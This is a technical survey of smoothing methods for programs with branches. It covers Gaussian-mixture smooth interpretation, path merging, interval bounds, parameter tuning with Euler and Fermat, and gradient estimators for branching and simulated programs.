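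Randone, Bortolussi and colleagues (2023), in *Inference of Probabilistic Programs with Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixtures*, correct the branch step in a method for programs that draw random numbers. After each test, they calculate the mean and covariance of the truncated bell curve (covariance describes how the variables vary together) and replace it with an ordinary bell curve that has the same values. In the worked example, this gives 0.698. Repeated tests still cause some error, but much less than in the 2010 algorithm. With x = 0 and σ = 1, the inputs that pass x > 0 have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, and an ordinary bell curve with those values has 9 percent of its area below zero. A second test of x > 0 should succeed with probability 1, but this method gives 0.91 and the 2010 algorithm gives 0.5.

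### Merging and the return of jumps

Without a limit, the list of components grows as fast as the number of paths. The 2010 algorithm limits the list to N components by merging pairs. A merged component has the combined weight of the pair and the weighted average of their means. To choose a pair, the algorithm multiplies each component's weight by the distance its mean would move, adds the two products, and picks the pair with the smallest sum. If the weights are v and w and the means are a distance d apart, the sum is 2vwd/(v + w), which is small if the means are close or one of the weights is tiny.

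Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama illustrate this by following the worked example with a second branch, which leaves x unchanged if x > 5 and otherwise adds 5. This produces four components. With N = 3, the algorithm merges the two that passed the test x > 5. Their combined weight is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, so merging them has a negligible effect on the result.

The merged component should also be wider than the originals, because it has to cover both means. The formula in the 2010 paper counts the squared distances between means twice. For two equally likely values, 0 and 1, with no noise, it gives a variance of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25. Randone and colleagues use the same criterion to choose which pairs to merge but calculate the variance correctly.

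Merging doesn't change the overall mean, so a merge just before the program ends has no effect on the estimate. Errors arise when the program later uses the merged values. For example, if a variable stores a machine's mode, and the machine is in mode 1 on one path and mode 3 on another, merging the paths with equal weight gives a mean of 2, though neither path was in mode 2.

Merging can also bring back jumps, because a tiny change in the input can change which pair the algorithm merges. Suppose three equally weighted components have means of 0, 1 and m for some variable, with negligible noise, and N = 2. The algorithm merges 1 with m if m is just below 2, and 0 with 1 if m is just above 2. Suppose the program next tests whether the variable exceeds 1.75. The true probability is one third in both cases, but the estimate jumps from 0.21 to 0.34 as m passes 2, even if the merged component has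 the correct variance.

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama looked for such jumps in a controller that turns a wheel to a target angle. They plotted its smoothed error against one of its parameters, with σ = 0.2 and N set to 30, 60, 90 and 150. Over most of the range, the curves were smooth and N made little difference. But as the parameter became more positive, the wheel became unstable and the differences between paths mattered more. The large jumps that appeared there with N = 30 had almost disappeared with N = 150. But a higher N slows the algorithm, so it is less suitable for large programs.

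They describe merging as the only approximation in the algorithm that can cause jumps. The rule for leaving loops can also cause them, because the number of passes is a whole number that depends on the input, but these jumps are tiny unless the outputs are very large.

Jumps are more serious for a search that follows slopes. In a small test program in *Smoothing Methods*, limiting the number of paths made the estimated slope erratic and sometimes gave it the wrong sign, which would send the search the wrong way. More accurate standard deviations, and branches that shifted the mean, made little difference by comparison. Merging also took most of the running time, because the algorithm compares every pair of components. Discarding the lowest-weight paths instead was up to a hundred times faster, but less accurate.

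Randone and colleagues had better results with merging, probably because they mostly wanted means. In one of their benchmarks, merging reduced the number of components from 1,774 to 27 and the running time from 12 seconds to 1.3 seconds, while the estimated mean stayed the same to three decimal places. Merging distorted the shape of the distribution more, moving the estimate of the most likely value from 0.22 to 0.29, when the correct value was 0.20.

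### Bounding the program from above and below

In the 2011 redesign, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama exactly smooth two simpler programs that bound the original from above and below. For any input and noise level, the method returns the interval between the two smoothed values.

The simpler programs are sums of pieces, and each piece is a linear function inside a box and 0 outside it. A box is a region in which each variable lies between two limits, which may be infinite. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama call such a sum an interval-guarded linear program. Boxes are convenient because the noise on each variable is independent, so an average over a box splits into integrals over one variable at a time. With a single variable, a piece that returns αx + γ for x between a and b has the average

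(αx + γ)(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + ασ(φ(A) − φ(B)),

where A = (a − x)/σ and B = (b − x)/σ. The program in the worked example is already a sum of two such pieces, x for positive inputs and 0 for the rest. Both bounds therefore equal the program itself. Setting a = 0, b = ∞, α = 1 and γ = 0 gives xΦ(x/σ) + σφ(x/σ), and the interval shrinks to the single number 0.698.

The method finds the pieces by abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by computing bounds that hold for every execution. It begins with one piece that covers all inputs. An assignment changes the linear functions and must itself be linear, so x := x·y is not allowed. A test shrinks the box to one that still contains every input that could pass. Repeating the test x > 0 therefore has no further effect, because the box already excludes negative inputs. Contradictory test results leave an empty box, which contributes nothing. If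 there are more than N pieces, the method replaces two of them with one that bounds both. A box could keep growing forever in a loop, so the method uses widening, a standard technique that extends the box's limits far enough for the analysis to stop.

This method also merges, but does so before receiving an input or a noise level. The same two formulas then apply to every x, so merging cannot cause a jump between one input and the next.

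The price is that the bounds can be loose. Consider

`if x₁ > x₂ then 1 else 0`

The inputs that return 1 fill half the plane, on one side of a diagonal line, and the only box that contains them all is the whole plane. A linear function that stays below the program everywhere can then be no higher than 0, and one that stays above it can be no lower than 1. The interval is [0, 1] at every input, even where x₁ = x₂ and the exact average is 0.5. (The branch rule in the paper enlarges the box but keeps the linear functions as they were. They have to change too, or the lower bound could end up above the program.)

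No choice of pieces can make the interval narrow for every program. The program built from Q has an average of either 0 or at least 1, so a method that always stopped and returned an interval less than 1 wide containing the average would solve the halting problem.

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama prove that their method has three properties. The first is soundness, meaning the interval always contains the exact smoothed value. The abstract interpretation bounds the original program between the two simpler ones, and averaging preserves this order because the Gaussian weights are all positive. The interval may not contain the original program's output. For the one-branch program with a = 2 and σ = 3, both ends of the interval at x = 4 are 0.748, but the program returns 1.

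Robustness means that both ends of the interval have derivatives of every order and slopes that grow at most linearly with x. The proof moves the derivative onto the Gaussian density, as in the gradient formula, splits the result into one-variable integrals, and shows that each is either bounded or grows linearly.

The third property, β-robustness, limits how fast the ends of the interval change with the noise level σ, which the program papers call β. This matters because the search for good parameters starts with a high noise level and lowers it in stages, starting each stage from the best point found in the previous one. If a small reduction in σ could change the function greatly, that point might be of little use. The proof is like the one for robustness, except that it differentiates the density with respect to σ.

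Both robustness proofs require σ to stay above a fixed positive number. This condition is necessary for the one-branch program because, at x = a + σ, the smoothed value changes with σ at a rate of about 0.24/σ, which is 0.24 at σ = 1 but 24 at σ = 0.01.

The 2011 paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how wide the intervals would be for realistic programs. A search minimises a single number, so it would have to use one end of the interval. The upper end would be the natural choice, since a low value there guarantees a low average. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's *Euler* describes a tool that tunes programs in a C-like language by smoothing them with the 2010 algorithm.

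## Tuning program parameters on the smoothed function

Engineers often know how a controller should work but not which parameter values to use. Parameter synthesis finds values that bring a program's behaviour as close as possible to a specification. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama designed smooth interpretation for this task. In their tests, searching the smoothed programs often found good values that the same search missed on the original programs, but it could also settle on poor ones.

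### From a controller to an error function

A search needs a single number to minimise. For the thermostat, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama add a model of the room to the controller's code, so the program simulates a series of temperature readings. With their constants, the temperature moves halfway to 150 between readings when the heater is on, and halfway to 0 when it is off. The specification lists the desired temperatures, and the program returns the distance between these and the simulated readings (the square root of the sum of squared differences).

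The error has plateaus because the two unknown thresholds appear only in comparisons. If the heater comes on at 40 degrees, the next two readings are 95 and 122.5, and the heater turns off at the same reading for any switch-off threshold between those numbers. The error jumps when a threshold passes one of the simulated temperatures and is otherwise constant.

### Lowering the noise in stages

Nelder–Mead search keeps one more trial point than there are unknowns. At each step it tries to replace the worst point, usually by reflecting it through the middle of the others. If the new point is very good, the search goes further in that direction. If it is bad, the search pulls the point inwards or shrinks the whole cluster. The search stops when the best value barely improves from one step to the next, so it stops immediately on a plateau.

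Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama put this search inside a loop:

1. Choose a random starting point and a large σ.
2. Run Nelder–Mead search on the smoothed error.
3. Reduce σ and search again from the point just found, until σ is very small.
4. Run the original program at the final point, and keep the point if its error is the lowest so far.
5. Start again from another random point until time runs out.

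Step 4 matters because a low smoothed error doesn't guarantee a low original error. A small program shows how the two can differ:

`if a < 4 then 1 else if a < 5 then 0 else if a < 9 then 0.5 else 1`

The output is the error, so the best values of a are from 4 up to 5. On the original program, a search from a = 11 starts on a plateau, but smoothing with σ = 3 gives a clear slope to the left. The table gives the exact minimum of the smoothed error at three noise levels.

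| σ | Minimum at a = | Smoothed error there | Original error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.11 | 0.647 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5.19 | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.56 | 0.067 | 0 |

At σ = 3, the wide region with an error of 0.5 shifts the minimum away from the best values. As σ falls, the minimum moves back, and each search starts close enough to the next minimum to find a slope. Going straight from σ = 3 to a tiny σ would leave the search at 6.11, where the function is nearly flat.

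The loop can also fail. Suppose the error is 0 between 0 and 1, 0.5 between 5 and 9, and 1 everywhere else. At σ = 3 the smoothed error has only one minimum, at about 6.5. As σ falls, the search settles near 7, where the error is 0.5. New starting points don't help, because every search begins at σ = 3 and reaches the same minimum. A search starting at a = 2 with σ = 0.5 would find the right answer. So the first σ can be too large as well as too small, and Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama give no rule for choosing it.

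Researchers in computer vision were using similar methods by the 1980s. *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls the approach Gaussian homotopy and notes that it is slow and sensitive to how quickly σ falls. Jang and colleagues instead keep σ fixed and exaggerate the differences between good and bad values before averaging. In the failed example, we could score each setting as 1 minus its error and raise the score to the tenth power. The best settings would still score 1, but those with an error of 0.5 would score only about 0.001, so the highest average would lie near the best settings even at σ = 3. Jang and colleagues prove that enough exaggeration brings the search close to the global optimum when the objective is continuous, but the objective for a program with branches may not be. Strong exaggeration also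 makes the averages harder to estimate from samples.

For functions with jumps, the known guarantees are weaker. In *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes*, Andrieu, Chopin and colleagues (2025) study a search that takes small steps down the slope of the smoothed function while σ shrinks. They allow jumps of limited size and prove that this slope tends to zero at the current point, provided σ doesn't shrink too fast. For example, if the nth step is proportional to 1/n, σ has to shrink more slowly than n^(−1/3). If the search converges to a point, that point is a candidate for a local minimum of the original function, but not necessarily the global minimum. The theorem does not cover Nelder–Mead search.

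### The thermostat, the gearbox and the wheel

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama tried smoothing on three simulated controllers. For the thermostat, they tracked at most two mixture components and plotted the error at σ of about 0.7, 2.2 and 7.1. As σ increased, the plateaus became a more even slope. They report that the search then converged rapidly, but they do not say how often it succeeded or how close it came.

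The gearbox program simulates a car accelerating through five gears, and the unknowns are the four speeds at which the car shifts up. The gears are most efficient at speeds of 5, 15, 25, 40 and 60 respectively, and the car has no drive for 0.8 seconds during each shift. The error measures how far the car is from a target speed over 20 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds. The correct settings are 14, 24, 40 and 65.

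The program has on the order of 2²⁰⁰ paths over 200 steps, but smooth interpretation kept at most 80 components. It had to track the next gear and the time left in each gear change precisely, because merging paths that differed in either would have made the result meaningless.

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama started the search with all four speeds at 50, 40 or 30. They compared practically no smoothing with σ = 1.5 and σ = 5, holding σ constant during each run. From 50 and 40, the unsmoothed search stayed on a plateau where every trial gave the same error, while the smoothed searches quickly found good settings, though not always the best ones. But from 30, the unsmoothed search found a better solution than the smoothed ones.

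The shape of the error explains both results. If the first change comes at 14, the car enters second gear at about that speed. Any lower setting for the second change makes it leave second gear immediately, so all those settings have the same error and form a plateau. Closer to the correct settings, the plateaus are only about one unit wide, because the car's speed rises by about one unit per step. A search that starts there can compare trial points on several plateaus and move toward lower error without smoothing.

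Smoothing also moved the minima and left some poor local minima in place. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama propose reducing σ gradually to address this, but they kept σ constant in the gearbox runs they plotted, so those runs do not test the remedy.

The third program is the wheel controller, which combines standard feedback with a brake and has a target angle of π radians. Its 11 unknowns are three controller coefficients and eight numbers that determine when to brake. The error is 0 if the wheel finishes within 0.00001 radians of the target and 10 otherwise, so all misses count equally. Averaging over noise turns this error into 10 times the probability of missing, so settings that are more likely to hit the target have a lower error.

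After 90 iterations with almost no smoothing, the search found settings that kept the brake on throughout and left the wheel drifting near its starting angle of 2 radians. With σ = 0.01, it found settings that turned the wheel steadily towards π and braked after about 6 time units to stop it there. But when Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama plotted the error against one coefficient, they found that increasing σ also created a local minimum near −0.1.

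Randone and colleagues later tested DeGAS, which uses gradients instead of Nelder–Mead search, on simplified versions of two of these programs. They used it to recover the settings that had produced 100 simulated runs. For the thermostat, it estimated thresholds of 16.78 and 19.97; the true values were 17 and 20. It was less accurate on a three-gear gearbox, where it estimated 8.69 and 19.24 instead of 10 and 20.

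### Parallel parking with Euler

The 2010 tests included too few runs to show how often smoothing helps. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama gave better evidence in 2012 with Euler. The programmer writes `??` in place of each unknown number, and Euler finds the numbers by running the search with decreasing σ.

The example is a car that parks itself between two others. The programmer plans for the car to reverse in a straight line, turn towards the kerb at time t₁, and turn away from it at time t₂. The unknowns are these two times and the two turning rates, and the error is the difference between the car's final position and the intended one.

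Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama ran Euler 100 times, starting each unknown at a random value between −10 and 10. In 68 runs, Euler reached an error of 10.6, the lowest that either method found. Nelder–Mead search without smoothing reached an error between 10 and 15 in only 26 of 100 runs. Its most common error was 40, which left the car badly parked.

This shows that one run of Euler is more likely to succeed than one plain search, but not that Euler is more efficient. Each Euler run consists of several searches, and each evaluation follows many paths through the program. If all 26 of the better plain searches reached 10.6, four plain searches would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one success, roughly the same as one run of Euler. The paper gives no running times, so we can't tell which is faster.

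A program with a low error can also fail to follow the programmer's plan. In the sample output, t₁ is about −37 and t₂ about −41, although the simulation starts at time 0. In the published code, the car would therefore pass through all three stages on the first step and never reverse in a straight line. Programmers can suggest a range for each unknown, but Euler uses it only to choose where the search begins.

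### Searching for a proof with Fermat

Some controllers need a proof of safety as well as a low error. In 2014, Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama, in *Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search*, presented Fermat, a tool that searches for both at once. The earlier methods tuned a program for a fixed set of inputs, whereas Fermat assumes that the inputs are random with a known distribution. One of the paper's examples is

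`if x > c then y := x + 1 else y := 10`

The input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and c is the parameter to tune. The goal is to minimize the average of y while keeping y within 10 of c. At c = 0 the average is 6, but y is too large one time in ten. At c = 1 there are no violations and the average is 6.85. Higher values of c only raise the average, so the best value is c = 1.

For longer programs, Fermat uses abstract interpretation to compute upper bounds on the average error and on the probability of breaking a safety condition. The analysis uses a kind of histogram, which records how much probability lies in each region but not where within it. Suppose x is between 0.5 and 1.5 with probability 0.21, and between 1.5 and 2.5 with probability 0.02. If c = 0.5, the analysis can prove that x exceeds c with probability at least 0.23. If c is slightly higher, all of the 0.21 might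 lie below it, so the provable probability drops to 0.02. The true probability changes smoothly if x has a continuous distribution, so the jump comes from the proof method.

Fermat therefore smooths the analysis. When a test splits a region in two, a sound analysis has to count both pieces in full, however small they are. Fermat instead gives a very small piece a low weight, which rises to 1 as the piece grows. This weighting is not Gaussian averaging. In Fermat, σ controls both how gradually the weights rise and the range of parameter values that the analysis considers around the current one.

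In another example, a program adds 5 to x if x is above 0.99 and subtracts 5 otherwise. The input lies between 0 and 1 with probability 0.4 and between 2 and 3 with probability 0.6. The sound upper bound on the average output is therefore 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2. If the first region ends at 0.99 instead of 1, no input in it passes the test, and the bound drops to about 3.2. With σ = 10, the two smoothed bounds differ by only about 0.1, but both are below 3, so the bound for the original region is far too low to be valid. With σ = 1, that bound is 7.02, which is still too low. The smoothed analysis is sound only in the limit as σ goes to zero.

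Fermat begins with a large σ and lowers it by a constant factor after each Nelder–Mead search. The search minimises the bound on the average error plus a penalty for exceeding the permitted probability of failure. After the last search, Fermat switches to the sound analysis and tries to prove that the parameters meet the safety conditions. If the proof fails, Fermat starts again from a random point. Any parameters it returns therefore meet these conditions, but it may never return any.

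Chaudhuri and colleagues tested Fermat on another thermostat, with the heater's power as a third unknown. The outdoor temperature clustered around 30, 35 and 50, and the target was close to 75. Each safety condition, such as keeping the room below 120 degrees, had to hold with probability 0.9. They compared three searches, each from 80 random starting points. The first used the smoothed bounds, the second used the sound bounds without smoothing, and the third ran the program on a fixed sample of inputs.

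Compared with the unsmoothed analysis, smoothing slightly lowered both the bound on the average error (p < 0.01) and the average error measured on random inputs (p = 0.027). The bounds on the probability of failure did not differ significantly (p = 0.25) and were close to zero in most runs with either method.

The search on sampled inputs found parameters with a lower measured error than the other two searches did, but the safety of those parameters was harder to prove. For 60 of its 80 solutions, the bound on the probability of failure was above 2.5 percent, and for 10 it was above 50 percent. These programs may fail much less often than that, since a high bound can mean that the analysis is imprecise. The other two searches avoided such parameters because they used the analysis to choose between candidates.

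The second test was a controller that steers one aircraft around another. The unknowns were the distance at which to begin the manoeuvre and the lengths of its stages, and the error was the total delay. Smoothing affected the error much more here than for the thermostat, although the delay is a linear function of the unknowns. The jumps came from the safety conditions, which the search had to satisfy while reducing the delay. Using the analysis during the search again made safety much easier to prove than sampling did, but smoothing the analysis did not significantly change the bound on failure.

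## Estimating the slope of a smoothed program by sampling

The largest controller in the 2010 tests had 11 unknowns. Later researchers wanted to tune programs with hundreds or thousands of unknowns, such as a simulated road network with 1,600 traffic lights. They used gradient descent, which needs the slope of the error with respect to each unknown. They mostly estimate the slope by running the program on random noisy inputs, an approach Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama had rejected. Weighting the program's outputs by the noise gives an estimate that is correct on average but varies a lot between runs. Averaging the program's derivatives often gives a much steadier estimate, but it ignores jumps in the output.

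### Weighting outputs or averaging derivatives

The noise-weighted estimator approximates the gradient of a smoothed function, ∇g(x) = E[f(x + ε) ε]/σ², by running the program on x + ε for many random draws of ε, multiplying each output by ε/σ², and averaging the results. Researchers also call it REINFORCE, the score-function estimator or the zeroth-order estimator.

The averaged-derivative estimator uses E[∇f(x + ε)] instead. Automatic differentiation computes the derivative along the path each noisy run takes, and the estimator is the mean of these derivatives. It is also called the reparameterization gradient or the first-order estimator.

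If f is Lipschitz, both estimators have the same expected value. One example is the program that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the average derivative is Φ(x/σ). The smoothed function is xΦ(x/σ) + σφ(x/σ), and its slope is also Φ(x/σ).

Averaging sampled derivatives fails for the one-branch program, `if x > a then 1 else 0`. Its derivative is 0 on both sides of the threshold, and a noisy input lands exactly on the threshold with probability zero. The average is therefore 0 at every x, however many samples we take, while the smoothed program's true slope at the threshold is 1/(σ√(2π)). Because every sampled derivative is 0, the sample variance is also 0 and does not reveal the error.

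The missing part has a simple form. If a program with one input jumps by heights h₁, h₂, … at the points c₁, c₂, …, then

g′(x) = E[f′(x + ε)] + Σ hⱼ q(cⱼ − x),

where q is the density of the noise. Each jump adds its height times the density of noisy inputs at that point. The one-branch program has a single jump of height 1 at a, which contributes q(a − x), the entire slope.

### Variance and baselines

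The noise-weighted estimator accounts for jumps, but it can need a very large number of runs. Suppose the program returns m at the current setting and has a constant slope k nearby, with no jumps in the range the noise covers. One noisy run gives the estimate (m + kε)ε/σ², which has mean k and variance m²/σ² + 2k². The first term grows without limit as σ shrinks, even though m does not affect the slope. With m = 10, k = 1 and σ = 0.1, it takes about a million runs to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

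Subtracting a fixed number b, called a baseline, from every output greatly reduces the estimator's variance. The estimator then averages (f(x + ε) − b)ε/σ² over the runs, and its expected value stays the same because the noise has mean zero. A natural choice is b = f(x), the output without noise, which requires one extra run. In the example, this removes m and leaves a variance of 2k² at every σ, so 200 runs are enough.

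A baseline helps less near a jump. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimate from a single run of the one-branch program with σ = 1.

| x | True slope | No baseline | Baseline f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.399 | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| a + 1 | 0.242 | 0.735 | 0.585 |
| a + 2 | 0.054 | 0.931 | 0.358 |
| a + 3 | 0.0044 | 0.993 | 0.121 |

At the threshold the program returns 0, so subtracting its output changes nothing. A baseline of one half, the average output there, would lower the standard deviation to 0.301. At a + 3, measuring the slope to within 10 percent takes about 5 million runs without a baseline and 74,000 with one.

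For other noise levels, the same table applies if we measure distances from a in units of σ and divide the slopes and standard deviations by σ. At the threshold, less noise therefore increases the slope and the estimate's standard deviation by the same factor, so the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy doesn't change.

The estimator's variance also grows with the number of parameters. For a linear program with n parameters, the variance summed over all coordinates is n + 1 times the squared length of the gradient, even with the baseline f(x). With 1,600 parameters, it takes about 1,600 runs to reduce the typical error to the length of the gradient. A single derivative of the same program gives the exact answer, so researchers have tried to correct the averaged-derivative estimator instead of abandoning it.

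### Probabilistic programs

*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) deals with programs that draw random numbers to describe how data might have arisen. The aim is to find which hidden values are likely, given the data. Variational inference approximates the answer with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and tunes its centre and width to maximise a score. That score is an average over random draws from the distribution, so the problem already includes smoothing.

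They use a small example to prove that averaging derivatives can give the wrong slope. A hidden number z comes from a standard normal distribution, and an observation comes from a bell curve centred on 5 if z is positive and on −2 otherwise. The observed value is 0, which makes a negative z about 36,000 times as likely as a positive one. The parameter to tune is the centre θ of a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The true slope of the score is −θ − 4.19e^(−θ²/2), but the averaged derivative is −θ. A search that follows the averaged derivative therefore settles at θ = 0 instead of the best value, about −1.45, and puts half of the curve over positive values of z, which the observation makes very unlikely.

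Lee and colleagues correct the estimate by adding an integral over the boundaries where the score jumps, which is the many-variable version of the sum over jumps above. Their method requires linear branch conditions and programs without loops, because it can sample points on a boundary efficiently only if the boundary is flat. The number of separate regions can grow very quickly, but the boundaries all lie on a set of flat surfaces, one for each `if` statement. At each step, their implementation picks one of these surfaces at random and samples only that one.

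They tested the method on models of a room's temperature, the number of messages a person sends per day, and deaths from influenza. The models had between 24 and 80 `if` statements. With the smaller of two step sizes, the variance of the corrected estimator was between 36 and 540,000 times lower than that of the noise-weighted estimator, but each step took roughly 4 to 14 times as long in their unoptimised prototype. The uncorrected averaged derivative is biased, and it reached a worse result than the corrected estimator on the temperature model. It still did better on all three models than the noise-weighted estimator, which is unbiased but evidently too noisy to be as useful.

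Khajwal, Ong and Wagner (2023), in *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing*, change the program instead of the estimator, replacing each branch with a weighted average of its two sides. The weight is an S-shaped function of w, the quantity that the branch compares with zero: 1/(1 + e^(−w/η)). A smaller η makes the curve steeper and closer to the original jump. The new program has no jumps, so averaging its derivatives gives the correct slope of the new program, though not of the original.

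They prove that the new program's average score approaches the original's as η shrinks, under conditions that a compiler can check. The main requirement is that every branch condition depend on a random draw. The one-branch program fails if it tests a parameter directly, because its average still jumps and no continuous function can stay close to both sides of a jump. Another of their counterexamples is

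`if 0 < 0 then θ² + 1 else (θ − 1)²`

This program always takes the second branch, so its minimum is at θ = 1. The smoothed version gives both branches a weight of one half, and its minimum is at θ = 0.5 for every η.

In experiments on five models, this method converged about as well as Lee and colleagues' method where both applied. Its variance, adjusted for running time, was 2 to 3,000 times lower. It also worked on a small neural network whose non-linear branch conditions rule out the boundary method. The plain averaged derivative made no progress on that network.

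### Simulators and jumps that samples miss

Engineers often train robot controllers in simulators that can compute derivatives of the outcome with respect to the controller's parameters. Contact and friction make the outcome jump, for example when a thrown ball just misses a target. Many simulators replace such jumps with steep but continuous slopes, which in theory makes the averaged derivative correct. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this average can still be badly wrong in practice.

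Suppose the one-branch program rises from 0 to 1 along a ramp 0.001 wide, and σ = 1. If noise is added to an input at the middle of the ramp, the probability that it stays on the ramp is about 0.0004. With 100 samples, there is a 96 percent chance that all of them miss the ramp. The estimate is then 0, although the true slope is about 0.4. If one sample lands on the ramp, the estimate is 10. The true variance is very large, but the sample variance is usually 0. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". Khajwal and colleagues' smoothed branches have the same problem if η is very small.

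This undermines the otherwise sensible approach of combining the two estimators by giving more weight to the one whose samples vary less. If every derivative is 0, the averaged derivative gets all the weight. Suh and colleagues therefore also compare the two estimates, and rely more on the noise-weighted one if the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

In their tests, using the derivatives alone often led the search to a worse solution rather than only slowing it down. In one task, a ball has to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum to it as possible. Following the averaged derivative kept increasing the momentum until the ball missed the bar, and the search couldn't recover. Searches using the noise-weighted and combined estimators stopped at a safer setting because some of their noisy runs had missed. In a tennis-like task, a controller with 21 parameters still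 missed many balls when trained on derivatives alone.

Continuous simulations can also favour the noise-weighted estimator. In a simulation of one block pushing another through a spring, using the derivatives gave faster progress when the spring was soft. With a spring 100 times stiffer, the derivatives varied so much that weighting the outputs worked better. In a chaotic system such as a double pendulum, small derivatives multiply over time until their variance is even larger. The noise-weighted estimator's variance depends on the size of the outputs, the number of noise variables and σ, but not on the size of the derivatives.

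Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed that jumps make the averaged derivative misleading. But the tolerance in the combined estimator needed careful tuning and ranged from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks. They replaced the tolerance with a test that compares how much the outputs vary with how much the derivatives vary. At the threshold of the one-branch program, half of the outputs are 0 and half are 1, yet every derivative is 0. No roughly quadratic function behaves like this, so the test rejects the derivatives and the method uses only the noise-weighted estimator. One setting of the test worked for all the tasks, even with few samples.

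Onoda and colleagues also tried three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, a hopping robot and a four-legged robot. They made ground contact 50 times stiffer than usual for the hopper and 10 times stiffer for the four-legged robot. Checking for jumps worked no better than weighting the estimators by their variance. Calculating the weights separately for each time step and each action helped on the two robots. On these tasks, variance was a bigger problem than missed jumps. But the simulated contacts were still continuous, so this doesn't show that jumps are harmless in programs with true branches.

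### Back to smooth interpretation

Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger applied these ideas to ordinary branching programs in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*. Their tool, DiscoGrad, translates C++ programs and can estimate the smoothed gradient in several ways. One method runs smooth interpretation and differentiates the weights and means of its mixture components, so it has the same errors from merging paths. Another, a new sampling method, averages derivatives and then adds the effect of the jumps.

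For each noisy run, the new method records how far every branch condition was from flipping and how that distance depends on each parameter. In the one-branch program, the distance is x + ε − a. The method estimates how densely these distances cluster around zero, which shows how likely a small change in x is to flip the branch. In this example, the density at zero is about q(a − x), the distance changes at rate 1 with x, and the outputs on the two sides differ by 1, so the result is close to the true slope. Unlike the boundary method of Lee and colleagues, this method doesn't need linear conditions, but it is only approximate, and deeply nested branches may receive too few samples.

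Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger also tested the noise-weighted estimator with and without the baseline f(x). Without the baseline, it needed orders of magnitude more samples for the same accuracy. They then used each estimator for gradient descent on four problems. They also ran two methods that need no slope on the same problems: simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate settings and recombines the best.

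| Problem | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booking limits for a hotel | 56 | Most methods reached similar revenue, and the genetic algorithm got close to it first |
| Neural network that runs an air conditioner | 82 | Smooth interpretation and the noise-weighted estimator with a baseline found the best solutions |
| Spread of a disease | 102 | The genetic algorithm was by far the fastest |
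| Timing of traffic lights | 100 to 1,600 | The new sampling method was the fastest |

Smooth interpretation also did well on the hotel problem while tracking only four paths. But its slopes were much too small, and sometimes zero, on the disease model, and it made little progress on the larger traffic networks. The new sampling method's lead was greatest with 1,600 traffic lights. That fits the variance formula above, since the noise-weighted estimator has to estimate every light's effect from only one output per run.

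The noise-weighted estimator with a baseline gave good results on every problem, although it only runs the program and uses no information about its branches. These results are averages of five runs, using the best of several noise levels and step sizes for each method. The paper concludes that gradient descent consistently beat global search, but this isn't true of the disease model.

### Recent approaches to branching programs

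Smoothing each branch separately remains popular because it is easy to add to existing code. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) does this for simulations of many interacting individuals. The program must run both sides of every smoothed branch, and the user must still choose a σ that is neither too large nor too small.

Others are trying to make sampling more efficient. *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2026) aims to reduce the variance of estimates that use only a program's outputs. *GradInf* (2026) treats constructing a gradient estimator as a probabilistic inference problem. It handles loops with a finite number of passes and both discrete and continuous random draws. It doesn't support unbounded recursion, which occurs in simulations of particle showers, or the baselines that reinforcement learning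 systems learn as they train.

It can also make sense not to smooth at all. *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program* (2026) keeps every branch exact and differentiates only the arithmetic on the path the program takes. As with Sheneman's compiler, a parameter that appears only in a branch condition gets no gradient, but the paper defends this as the true gradient of the program that ran. In return, the user doesn't have to choose a noise level, and the program's output stays exact. This approach suits programs whose important parameters are in their arithmetic.

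*Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (2026) computes gradients for nearby alternatives without averaging them. When an input is close to a point where an operation such as a maximum or an absolute value switches branches, the method reruns the program along each alternative and returns the set of gradients. For the maximum of two nearly equal numbers, the set shows that either number could determine the result. For the one-branch program, though, both alternatives are flat, so gradients alone would still give a search no direction.

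### The earlier meaning of "randomized smoothing"

Optimization researchers used the name "randomized smoothing" years before Cohen and colleagues applied it to classifiers. Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright's *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) adds noise to the unknowns of a minimisation problem. The functions being minimised are convex (bowl-shaped) and may have kinks, as the absolute value does at zero. For smooth functions, researchers already knew that less noisy slope estimates could make a search converge faster. Duchi and colleagues knew of no such result for functions with kinks and used smoothing to obtain one.

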